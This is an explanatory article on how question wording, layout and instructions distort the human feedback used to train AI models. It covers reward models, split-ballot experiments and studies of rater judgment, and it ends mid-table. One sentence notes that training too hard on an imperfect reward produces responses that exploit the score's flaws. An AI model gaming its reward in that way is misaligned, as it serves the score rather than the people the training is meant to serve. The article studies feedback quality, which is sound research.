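# How question wording distorts human feedback used to specify AI behaviour

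## How people's answers become AI behaviour

Human feedback is people's judgments about an AI system's outputs, or about the rules it should follow, that developers use to shape its behaviour. People give much of this feedback by answering questions. A company shows a paid worker two chatbot replies and asks which is better. It shows another worker an online comment and asks whether the comment is hateful, or it asks members of the public how a chatbot should handle a political request.

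Survey researchers have long known that answers depend partly on how a question is asked. *Experiments for Evaluating Survey Questions* (Krosnick, 2010) reviews a hundred years of experiments that compare different ways of asking about the same thing. The instrument is everything a respondent sees, including the question, instructions, examples, response options and layout. A wording effect is a systematic difference in answers that comes from the instrument rather than the thing being judged. Wording effects distort the published percentages in opinion polls, and when they occur in human feedback they can change how a widely used AI system behaves.

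### Three routes

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text from a vast amount of writing. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant, and they use most of people's answers at this stage.

People's answers best-known route into AI behaviour is preference data, which record which of two or more responses a rater chose, or how the rater scored them. A rater is a person who judges AI outputs or other items for training or evaluation. Developers use these records to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. They then use its scores to train the assistant. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. Developers ask for comparisons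 because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

The second route uses labels. A rater judges an item against a written standard, called the annotation guidelines, and records, for example, whether a post contains hate speech or whether a reply follows the user's instructions. Developers use these labels for initial training, later refinement and testing finished models. In a newer form of this work, professionals also write the standard. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on people who work as AI trainers, follows a former content marketer whose first project was to write questions a user might ask, then ideal answers, then a detailed list of what made each answer ideal, which developers call a rubric. On a second project, the former marketer rated real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions.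 Developers can also use rubrics directly in training, by having an AI model grade each response against the rubric and using the grade as the reward.

The third route goes through a behaviour specification, a document stating how a model should behave. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as a target that the company trains towards and evaluates against. Public input can change the text. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Without reading the specification, each participant ranked four candidate responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. Researchers and a reasoning model then looked for places where these rankings departed from the specification and drafted changes. Internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected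 the rest. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with participants, so the changes depend on the company's interpretation of their answers.

### One judgment, from the screen to the model

People's answers shape AI behaviour most directly through preference data. In an example adapted from Lambert, a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. Response A warmly calls the reaction normal and suggests one practice run and then some rest. Response B bluntly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The rater sees both under the question "Which response is more helpful?", with five options running from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". The rater clicks "A is slightly better".

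Some of a rater's answer is lost before the reward model is trained. In early work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, raters chose among eight grades of preference, but the reward model was trained only on which response won. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), represents each record as a prompt, the preferred response and the other response. The record does not include the question that the rater answered.

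The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer now produces one number, a score, for any prompt and response. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks A. r_A and r_B are the scores, or rewards, of the two responses, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 0.5 when they are equal, 0.73 when A's score is higher by 1, and 0.88 when it is higher by 2.

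Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from raters' choices. Suppose a rater chose the warm response, but the reward model initially scores it 0.1 and the blunt one 0.3. The formula then gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.45. The training procedure measures the error as the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.80, and adjusts the model to reduce it. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would rise to 0.55 and the error would fall to 0.60. Over many thousands of records, the reward model learns which features of a response are associated with being chosen, perhaps including warmth.

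In the last stage, the assistant writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring text more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting point, because training too hard on an imperfect score produces responses that exploit the score's flaws. Liu and colleagues give the mathematical optimum of this trade-off, which multiplies the original odds of response A over response B by exp((r_A − r_B)/τ), where r_A and r_B are the responses' scores and τ (tau) is the strength of the penalty. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. This method usually uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, so the same choices determine its results.

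### How a person arrives at an answer

The discussion above treats a rater's click as a measure of what the rater prefers. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, apply to AI raters a standard four-step account from survey methodology of how people answer questions. A respondent understands the question and its options, recalls relevant information, combines it into a judgment, and reports the judgment by fitting it to one of the available answers.

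In the example of the panicking speaker, the rater has to understand whether "helpful" means calming the user or improving the talk. They might recall their own last presentation, or a line in the instructions about unnecessary length. They then judge the responses by weighing comfort against practical advice, and report the result by deciding whether a mild leaning deserves "slightly better" or "tie". Wording can affect any of these steps. They need not happen in strict order, since reading the options can lead a rater to reinterpret the question.

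Answering carefully is tiring, especially after dozens of comparisons. Many respondents satisfice, which means that they give an acceptable answer with little effort instead of working out an accurate one. They may recall only what comes to mind first, or take the first option that seems reasonable. Eckman and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which respondents left some options in a list unread, and other work showing that respondents tend to skip instructions and seldom click on definitions, especially when they think they already know what a term means. Shortcuts become more common as a questionnaire gets longer. They also increase the questionnaire's influence on answers, because a person who has not worked out an answer has little to go on except the cues on the screen. Opinion questions are vulnerable to this influence even when respondents make an effort, because people often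 form the opinion on the spot.

Applying survey findings to raters relies partly on inference. Rating looks like taking a web survey, but a survey asks many different questions and then ends, whereas raters judge long runs of similar items and often choose when to stop. Raters also mostly judge something other than themselves, which is the main subject of most survey questions. Preference comparisons fall in between, since "which is better?" often asks for a personal opinion. Eckman and colleagues present many of their points as hypotheses, and in 2024 they knew of no research on whether clearer wording or an easier reading level in raters' instructions improves the labels.

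### Isolating the effect of wording

Researchers test whether wording matters with a split-ballot experiment, in which they randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question and compare the answers. In an invented example, a developer shows 2,000 raters the two responses to the panicking speaker. The developer asks a random half "Which response is more helpful?" and the other half "Which response would help this user more?" In the first group 54% choose the warm response, and in the second 46% do.

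The responses, layout and pay were the same for both groups. Raters were randomly assigned a question, so the two groups should have about the same mix of patient and impatient people, and of people who like warmth and people who find it cloying. Chance could still produce a gap, but with 1,000 raters in each group its typical size is about 2.2 points, and a gap of 8 points is more than three and a half times that. The remaining explanation is the question's wording. This conclusion depends on random assignment. If one contractor's workers had seen the first version and another's the second, the gap might only reflect differences between the two workforces.

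A split ballot measures the difference between the answers to two wordings, but by itself it can't show which wording gets closer to the truth. To find that out, Krosnick suggests checking which version's answers correlate better with something they should correlate with, or which version gets more consistent answers when the same people are asked again weeks later. The difference can also understate how many raters the wording affects. If the second wording turned 15% of raters away from the warm response and drew another 7% to it, the gap would be 8 points even though the wording had changed 22% of raters' answers.

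Asking each rater both versions would reveal those individual changes, but people remember their first answer and try to stay consistent with it, or they assume the two questions must differ in meaning and look for the difference. Krosnick therefore strongly prefers giving each version to a separate group.

### Why more data does not help

Developers often respond to noisy data by collecting more of it, which reduces random error. The standard error of a percentage is the typical distance between a sample's result and the result from an unlimited number of such respondents. When answers split about evenly, it equals the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / n, where n is the number of independent answers, so it shrinks as n grows. However, collecting more answers does not shrink the 8-point gap in the invented experiment.

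| Independent answers to each version | Standard error of each percentage | Gap between the two wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 8 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 8 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 8 points |

With 10,000 answers, a developer who used only the first wording would be confident that between 53% and 55% of raters prefer the warm response. One who used only the second would be just as confident of 45% to 47%. Neither dataset contains any sign of the other. (Real feedback is also less independent than the table assumes, because one rater may supply hundreds of answers. That makes the random error larger than the count suggests and leaves the gap where it was.)

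The Bradley-Terry formula turns these percentages into rewards. A 54% share for the warm response gives it a reward 0.16 higher than the blunt one's, and a 46% share gives it a reward 0.16 lower. If τ is 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, and the assistant starts out equally likely to write either reply, then at the mathematical optimum the first wording makes the assistant about five times as likely to write the warm reply as the blunt one. The second wording does the reverse. Actual training stops short of the optimum, and a reward model learns from many pairs at once. A wording effect therefore matters this much only if it consistently favours the same kind of response, but nothing in the procedure corrects for one that does.

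Statistical refinements for unreliable raters don't correct for wording effects. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the reward difference between two replies by a number β (beta) for each rater, which is large for raters whose choices track the rewards closely and near zero for those who choose almost at random. This accounts for carelessness, which pulls every percentage towards 50. A wording effect that favours warm replies shifts the percentages towards those replies, and a model fitted to the answers will record the shift as a real preference for warmth.

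### Human feedback in 2026

Developers now rely on human answers for a smaller part of training than they did in 2022. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program, rather than a human rater, checks the output, for instance by running code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. AI models also now do much of the rating. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. AI-written example answers have largely replaced human-written ones. Academic studies find that AI judgments work about as well as human ones for preference data, yet the leading companies still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage. The exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is not public.

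Automatic checks work only for tasks with checkable answers. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that many realistic language tasks lack a reliable verifier, and they see reliance on human feedback growing for that reason. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most model providers depend heavily on RLHF, but notes that they disclose little.

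Spending also shows demand for human judgment. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data and evaluate models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier and about 91% of it from AI developers, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour for such work by October. These sums pay for writing rubrics and testing models as well as comparing responses, so they don't measure demand for preference data alone.

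Human answers still matter when AI raters supply the feedback. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but low in bias, while AI data are less noisy but more biased, which makes human answers the standard for judging AI raters. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) applies that standard by defining bias as any difference between an AI rater's preference probabilities and those of humans. By that definition, an AI rater that exactly reproduced a wording effect in the human answers would count as unbiased.

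## The question put to raters who compare two responses

A developer who shows a rater two responses also has to say what makes one better. Suppose a user has quit their job to sell candles and asks a chatbot to look over their budget. Response A points out that the budget omits rent. Response B praises the plan and suggests some first steps.

"Which do you prefer?" is about the rater's own taste, and a rater who likes encouragement may pick B. "Which is more helpful?" is about this user, and the same rater may now pick A because it points out a missing rent bill that could make the business fail. "Which should an AI say?" is about everyone who sends a message like this one, and the rater may go back to B, worried about users who would take criticism badly. These answers don't contradict one another, but the training record leaves out the question, so a developer can't tell which standard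 the rater applied.

### Three roles for a rater's answer

The right question depends on how the developer intends to use the answer. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles a rater's answer can play: extension, evidence and authority.

When raters act as an extension of the developer, they judge responses that the developer has no time to judge. A suitable question is "Which best fits company policy?", and the developer can overrule the answer. When raters provide evidence, their answers inform the developer about a fact, as in "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?", or about a community's views, as in "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" When raters have authority, they have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public. Coyne's sample question is "Do you think the system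 should not be able to produce this output?" Coyne thinks a lone rater lacks this authority, but a randomly chosen and representative group can have it if the developer consents.

The raters' role determines what their disagreement means. Suppose 70 of 100 raters call a joke offensive and 30 don't. If the raters are extending the developer's judgment, the developer can look at the joke and declare one side mistaken. If they are giving evidence about a community's views, the 70–30 split is the finding, and recording only "offensive" loses part of it. If they hold authority, a majority vote might settle the matter, though Coyne thinks choosing this rule requires a further moral argument about fairness. Dropping the 30 dissenters from the pool could make sense in the first case, but it would spoil a measure of community opinion and take away the representativeness that gives a group its authority.

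Coyne finds all three roles in published work, often with no clear statement of which one applies. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured job candidates who agreed with them. In early work, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. But the InstructGPT researchers also told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whose idea of harm to use. One rater might apply company policy, another a personal view and a third the standards of their community. Coyne calls this mixture fragmentation and suggests that it partly explains why raters so often disagree. This is a hypothesis from a philosophical analysis, and Coyne calls for experiments on how instructions change the way raters approach their task.

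Coyne recommends splitting the overall judgment into separate questions and using raters' answers differently for each. Answers about medication doses should serve as evidence about facts, and answers about offensive language as evidence about community standards. The chatbot's tone should mostly be up to the developer, while raters' answers on political controversies should carry authority. Somebody must still decide how much each answer counts in the final reward, but Coyne argues that a single overall question already involves such a weighting, which nobody has stated.

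### Which distortions survive a comparison

A simple model makes it possible to work out what that hidden weighting does. Suppose the reward that raters' choices imply for a response is a weighted sum of its qualities:

r = Σ_k w_k(q) f_k

Here f_k is the amount of quality k in the response, such as its accuracy or its warmth, and w_k(q) is the weight that raters give to that quality when they answer question q. In the Bradley-Terry formula, only the difference in reward counts:

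r_A − r_B = Σ_k w_k(q) (f_k,A − f_k,B)

Suppose response A is one unit more accurate, response B is one unit warmer, and they are otherwise alike. The difference is then the weight on accuracy minus the weight on warmth. The numbers below are illustrative.

| What the wording does | Weight on accuracy | Weight on warmth | r_A − r_B | Raters choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 45% |
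| Adds 0.5 to the reward of both responses | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Doubles both weights | 1.6 | 2.0 | −0.4 | 40% |
| Moves weight from warmth to accuracy | 1.2 | 0.6 | +0.6 | 65% |

A wording that makes raters more generous towards everything has no effect on a comparison, because the extra 0.5 appears in both rewards and cancels. A score for a single response would include the full 0.5. Comparisons therefore have the advantage of removing any distortion that treats the two responses alike. If the wording doubles both weights, raters become more decisive but still prefer B.

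Comparing two responses does not protect against a question that changes what raters look for. If the wording shifts weight between accuracy and warmth, it changes which response wins, and in the same direction for every pair in which one response is more accurate and the other warmer. A reward model will learn that pattern and apply it to responses that no rater has seen.

Fragmentation fits the same model. If half the raters use the first set of weights and half use the last, about 55% of them choose A. The reward model then learns roughly the average of the two groups, a slight preference for accuracy that neither group has.

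The weighted sum is a simplification. Some raters may reject a response for a serious factual error however warm it is, and no fixed set of weights describes them. The cancellation also fails when a shift affects only one of the two responses, as when raters habitually choose whichever comes first.

### An experiment that changed only the question

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rewording the comparison question changes what raters look for. Participants compared short drives by a delivery van through a grid world, a map made of squares. The van pays for fuel with every move, picks up coins worth one point each, gains 50 points at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. The researchers taught all participants these values before asking for any comparisons.

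A participant can judge a three-step path by its partial return, which is the score the van collects along the way, and by the change in the best score the van can still collect afterwards. Someone who counts only the partial return may favour a van that picks up coins while wandering off course, but someone who counts both equally will favour a van that spends fuel driving straight to its destination. The second person is minimising regret, the gap between the best total available at the start and the best total still possible after the path. In the weighted sum, the two features have weights of 1 and 0 for partial return, and 1 and 1 for regret.

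The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three questions. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers meant the second question to encourage judgments by partial return and the third to encourage judgments by regret. The analysis used nine people per group. Each person compared 50 pairs of paths, and all three groups judged the same set of pairs.

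In a follow-up with ten people per group, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that send the van to another tunnel at random. When chance is involved, a bad decision can have a good result, just as buying a lottery ticket can be a mistake even for the person who wins. The random tunnels therefore allowed a third standard, the change in expected return, which takes account of where the van actually ended up, including by luck. To encourage people to use this standard, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

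The table shows how often participants' choices matched the standard that each question was meant to encourage.

| Experiment | Reworded question | Intended standard | Match under "Which path do you prefer?" | Match under the reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomness | "…better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| No randomness | "…better decision-making?" | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
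| Random tunnels | "…prefer to start with?" | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Random tunnels | "…better decision-making?" | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Only the shift towards partial return was statistically significant (p = 0.016). On a second measure, which allows for random error in people's choices, the researchers again found a significant intended shift only for partial return. They describe that effect as relatively small. On the second measure, "prefer to start with" also significantly shifted people's choices in the tunnel experiment, but towards regret, which was not the intended direction.

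The control question helps explain the weak results for "better decision-making". People asked only which path they preferred already agreed with regret about 70% of the time, so a question meant to increase that agreement could have little effect. In this task, the neutral-looking question "Which path do you prefer?" mostly drew judgments about good driving decisions. The van's future prospects influenced people's choices under all three questions in the first experiment, even the one about immediate outcomes.

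The researchers then tested whether the question affects what a machine learns. They trained reward functions, which assign points to events in the grid world, on random portions of each group's choices. They counted how often the result led a simulated van to drive nearly optimally, meaning that its score was more than 90% of the way from that of random driving to the best possible. In the first experiment, both reworded questions produced near-optimal driving more often than the control question, provided the learning algorithm assumed the matching standard. With random tunnels, "prefer to start with" also did better, while "better decision-making" helped only when the training sets were larger. The researchers judged these results from graphs, without significance tests. Some of the improvement may be luck, since "better decision-making" improved learning in the first experiment but had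 no detectable effect on the choices themselves.

The researchers excluded 33 of the 60 people recruited for the first experiment for failing checks of attention or understanding. They did so after random assignment, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than the question they were asked. The significance tests also treated some 430 choices per group as separate observations, although each group had only nine people. One or two unusual participants could account for much of a ten-point gap.

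### Training raters in a standard

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got larger effects by teaching participants how to judge. Ten people per group learned to calculate either partial return or regret, practised on example pairs and received feedback. Agreement with partial return was 75.5% among those who had learned it, compared with 53.7% in an untrained group. For regret, the figures were 75.4% and 68.8%. Both differences were significant. The trained groups also answered more explicit questions, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of wording.

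Showing the relevant numbers beside each path had a similar effect, even though the researchers never told participants to use them. This method has little practical use because developers must already know how many points everything is worth.

Training carried over only partly to a new setting. When participants trained on the delivery van then judged a spaceship game with different values, those trained in partial return agreed with it 86% of the time, compared with 60% of the time for untrained participants. Training in regret made no difference, as trained and untrained participants both agreed with it about 73% of the time. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and these participants reported more trouble concentrating.

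Trained raters can also apply a standard that they don't fully share. On a seven-point scale from "always disagreed" to "always agreed", people who had learned to use partial return in the delivery task rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on average, while those who had learned to use regret rated theirs at 6.3. Under extension this hardly matters, because the developer wants raters to apply the developer's standard, but it would matter a great deal if the developer then presented the data as evidence of what people want.

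### From driving paths to chatbot responses

The advantage of the grid world is that the researchers knew how many points everything was worth and had taught this to every participant. They could therefore see that a question changed how people turned the same values into a choice. Nobody has a table of points for a chatbot's reply to a worried candle seller, so a split ballot there could show that wording mattered, but not which question came closer to what raters value.

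The contrast between partial return and regret does not apply to most chatbot comparisons. It arises because a path is one part of a longer sequence of decisions. Preference training usually treats a chatbot's whole response as a single decision, which makes the two standards equivalent. The contrast could apply when raters judge part of a long conversation, or part of a task that an AI agent carries out in many steps. A rater who sees an agent's first ten actions could reward the progress so far or the soundness of the approach.

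The experiments show that a few words in the question can change which standard people apply, even when they have just learned exactly what everything is worth. The size of the effect in a grid world is a poor guide to its size for written responses. It might be larger there, because "helpful" leaves more room for interpretation than a score in points, or smaller, because raters have firmer habits in judging prose than in judging van routes.

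### When people know that they are training an AI

"Which should an AI say?" also differs from the other two questions by reminding raters that their answer will shape an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, showed that this knowledge can change people's choices. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer.

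In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, some from an AI and some from other people. About half learned that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and they saw the reminder "Offer used to train AI" in every round. This group rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the group that knew nothing about training (p = 0.01). The two groups treated fair offers alike. Since a rejected offer pays nothing, people were giving up money to teach the AI to be fair.

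Participants who gave up money by rejecting unfair offers might have hoped to earn it back when they met the AI again. A second experiment therefore included people who were training an AI that only others would meet, and they too rejected more unfair offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found the same pattern across five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who had trained an AI kept behaving this way in a later session, after the researchers had told them that their choices would no longer train anything.

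Whether this counts as a distortion depends on how the developer will use the answer. The result is misleading if the developer wants to know which offers people would ordinarily accept, but it may be better if the aim is to learn how people think an AI should treat others. Many paid raters know what their work is for, so the effect may already be present in much preference data, however the question is worded. Because the effect persists, it is also a problem for developers who use the same raters for several tasks. A week of deciding what an AI should say could affect raters' later answers about what they themselves prefer. The last two points are inferences from a game about money, in which nobody compared written responses.

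Raters who think about an AI's future behaviour may also consider its capabilities. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, told participants that their preferences would help to improve a self-driving car. One group first saw a video of the car driving well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared pairs of legal drives, one faster and one more cautious. The analysis covered 46 people per group and included only the answers they were extremely confident in. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious drives more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small and neither group differed detectably from the one that saw no video. Similarly, a rater could prefer a bold medical answer if they trust the system, but a referral to a doctor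 if they don't.

### What a single overall score underweights

The grid-world participants knew the value of every coin, but for written responses, researchers have to infer from raters' answers how much weight they give to each quality. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) made an early attempt at this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. One group of raters scored responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, imagining how happy they would be to receive each one. A different group checked the same responses for ten kinds of error. The study covered 900 texts by four language models and human writers.

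The researchers then estimated how far each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors, and errors that misrepresented material in the user's request, lowered it much less. A developer who asked only how good a response was would therefore have collected data in which a wrong answer lowered the score less than an unhelpful refusal. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no measurable influence, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of responses, so the study could hardly have detected any effect.

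Hosking and colleagues also asked the error-checking group to give an overall score after going through the list. In almost every case, these scores tracked the errors more closely than did the scores from people who had never seen the list. The researchers concluded that checking for errors first changes what raters look for when they give an overall score. If so, it changes the weights raters use to judge real chatbot text. However, the same people marked the errors and gave the scores, so a rater who disliked a response might have marked more errors and also scored it lower, which would strengthen the link without any change in weights.

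How raters weigh different qualities matters less if they misjudge those qualities. In a further experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either confidently or cautiously, then compared the errors raters reported with those the researchers found by carefully checking a smaller sample. Raters reported factual errors in 2.2% of the confident responses, while the researchers found them in 24.6%. For cautious responses, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%. The error rates are those of 2023 models, but the gap between raters and researchers reflects human judgment, and it was much wider for confident responses.

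In the weighted sum, this is an error in f_k, the perceived accuracy of a response. It does not cancel out in a comparison when one response sounds more confident than the other. Asking "Which response is more accurate?" would not remove the error and could make it worse, because the question would put more weight on accuracy, which raters had misjudged in favour of the confident response.

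## Asking for facts, asking for rule violations, and the instructions around them

Developers also ask raters to judge single items against a written policy. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joking toast for their brother's wedding, and the reply includes the line "Tom has the emotional range of a parking meter." The developer's policy forbids replies that insult people. The developer could ask raters a factual question, "Does this reply contain an insult?", and count every yes as a violation. Or the developer could show raters the policy and ask, "Does this reply break the rule?"

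Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that the two methods don't identify the same violations, even though the policy forbids exactly what the factual question names. The factual question is attractive in practice because a developer can reuse the answers when the policy changes.

### Four invented codes

The researchers wrote four short codes: a dress code for an office or school, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building, and guidelines for an online forum. Each code listed three features, any one of which made an item a violation. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments in which at least one feature was arguably present.

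The researchers recruited 3,373 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. A factual group marked which of the three features were present, without seeing the code. The researchers recorded a violation for each rater who marked any feature. A rule group read the code, answered whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified the answer. Twenty people from each group judged each item, which gave 40,000 judgments per group for each code.

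The factual group produced more violations under all four codes.

| Code | Features that make an item a violation | Extra violations in the factual group |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
| Meals | High sugar; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
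| Pets | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

Balagopalan and colleagues also report the average size of the gap on each item regardless of direction, which was about 10 points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and pets. The figures in the table are a better guide, because small groups differ by chance. Two groups of 20 people drawn from an evenly split population would typically differ by about 13 points even if they answered an identical question.

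Contested items changed most. When the researchers tested each item separately, the two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of all the meals, and on 63% of the meals where at least a fifth of the factual answers disagreed with the rest. The groups differed significantly on only 3.5% of the comments, which is no more than chance could produce, since a test at the usual 5% threshold can flag up to one item in twenty when nothing has changed. The evidence for comments therefore comes from the small average shift across all 2,000 of them.

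The experiment was not a true split ballot because the researchers did not assign raters to questions purely at random. They released the jobs for one group after another and barred people from joining a second group for the same code. The gap remained after they adjusted for demographic differences, but they had demographic data for only some of the raters.

### Why the factual question finds more violations

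The rule group may have answered differently because it knew more about the situation, since "high skin exposure" could mean one thing for a night out and another for an office. To test this, the researchers gave a third group the factual questions along with their purpose, for instance to evaluate whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". This group's answers still differed significantly from the rule group's. For meals and pets, where the gap was largest, the added context had no significant effect on the factual answers. For comments, it raised the share of items with a significant difference from about 4% to 10%.

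Another possible explanation is that people were reluctant to call something a "violation". On a sample of the items, the researchers asked whether the item complied with the code instead, and found no significant difference. Whether raters gave their verdict before or after marking the features also made no significant difference. Wording and order could still have small effects, but probably not large enough to explain a 15-point gap.

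The way the researchers combined the factual answers could also inflate the count of violations, since one mistaken yes out of three is enough for a violation. If each feature drew a mistaken yes from 5% of raters, independently of the others, about 14% of raters would record a violation. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rule group was also less likely to mark 11 of the 12 individual features as present. Ambiguity alone doesn't explain the gap either, because vague terms such as "large" should scatter both groups' answers rather than push one group consistently towards yes.

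Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the item the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. A factual mistake only misdescribes something, but a wrong verdict may harm someone. This idea has a simple mathematical form. Let p be a rater's probability that the item really has the forbidden feature, C_F the cost of a false accusation, and C_M the cost of missing a real violation. Answering "violation" has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F, and answering "no violation" has an expected cost of p × C_M. The rater therefore does better to answer "violation" only when

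p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false accusation is twice as bad, the threshold rises to 0.67.

Suppose 100 raters judge the wedding toast. They treat both mistakes as equally bad when they answer the factual question, but treat a false accusation as twice as bad as a missed violation when they judge whether the toast breaks the rule. The numbers are invented.

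| Raters | Their probability that the line is an insult | "Does this reply contain an insult?" | "Does this reply break the rule?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 35 | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| 25 | 0.4 | No | No |
| 20 | 0.1 | No | No |
| **Share answering yes** | | **55%** | **20%** |

The majority verdict has flipped even though nobody has changed their mind about the joke. If the developer trains a chatbot on the factual answers, it learns to avoid jokes that most of these raters would have allowed. A reply that called the user a worthless idiot would get almost the same result from both questions, because nearly every rater would put its probability well above either threshold. This fits the finding that contested items changed most.

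The benefit of the doubt remains a hypothesis, since the researchers did not measure how bad raters thought a mistake would be. It doesn't easily explain the meal policy, which had one of the two largest gaps even though rejecting a plate of fried food accuses nobody. The formula also implies that the gap could reverse where missing a violation is the worse mistake. If the policy forbade instructions for making poison, and raters thought a missed violation was three times as bad as a false alarm, their threshold would fall to 0.25, and they would report more violations when asked the rule question than when asked the factual one. None of the four codes covered anything that dangerous, so the experiment can't show whether this happens.

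### What models learn from each set of answers

Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each group's answers, then tested them on new items against the rule group's verdicts. The classifiers trained on factual answers were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. Training on factual answers reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, training a small language model on rule verdicts instead of factual answers improved accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the factual answers and switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%. The results for comments varied considerably between training runs, and in some tests the loss of accuracy was not significant.

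The researchers treated the rule group's verdicts as the correct answers, which assumes that asking about rule violations is the right question. They defend this choice for systems meant to reproduce human judgment, but they leave open whether people judge better when they settle the facts first. Courts often put the verdict first. Juries usually return a verdict without first reporting their factual findings, and US Supreme Court justices vote on the outcome before one of them writes out the reasons. A developer might still prefer factual answers because they are easier to check, but the experiment shows that using them produces a stricter system than people would have produced by applying the rule themselves.

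These classifiers were from an earlier generation, and the evidence for a gap between factual and rule questions still appears to come mainly from this one study. But the method it tested has become more common. In training with rubrics, an AI grader checks for listed features, as the factual group did, so it could penalise borderline responses more harshly than people would. Balagopalan and colleagues tested only human raters, and AI graders may not give the benefit of the doubt as people do.

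### The same questions on different screens

Answers can also shift when the definitions stay the same and only the layout changes. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned each of 917 Americans to one of five layouts of the same task, which was to judge tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. Everyone first read the same definitions and examples. In each layout, three people judged each of the 3,000 tweets.

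| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

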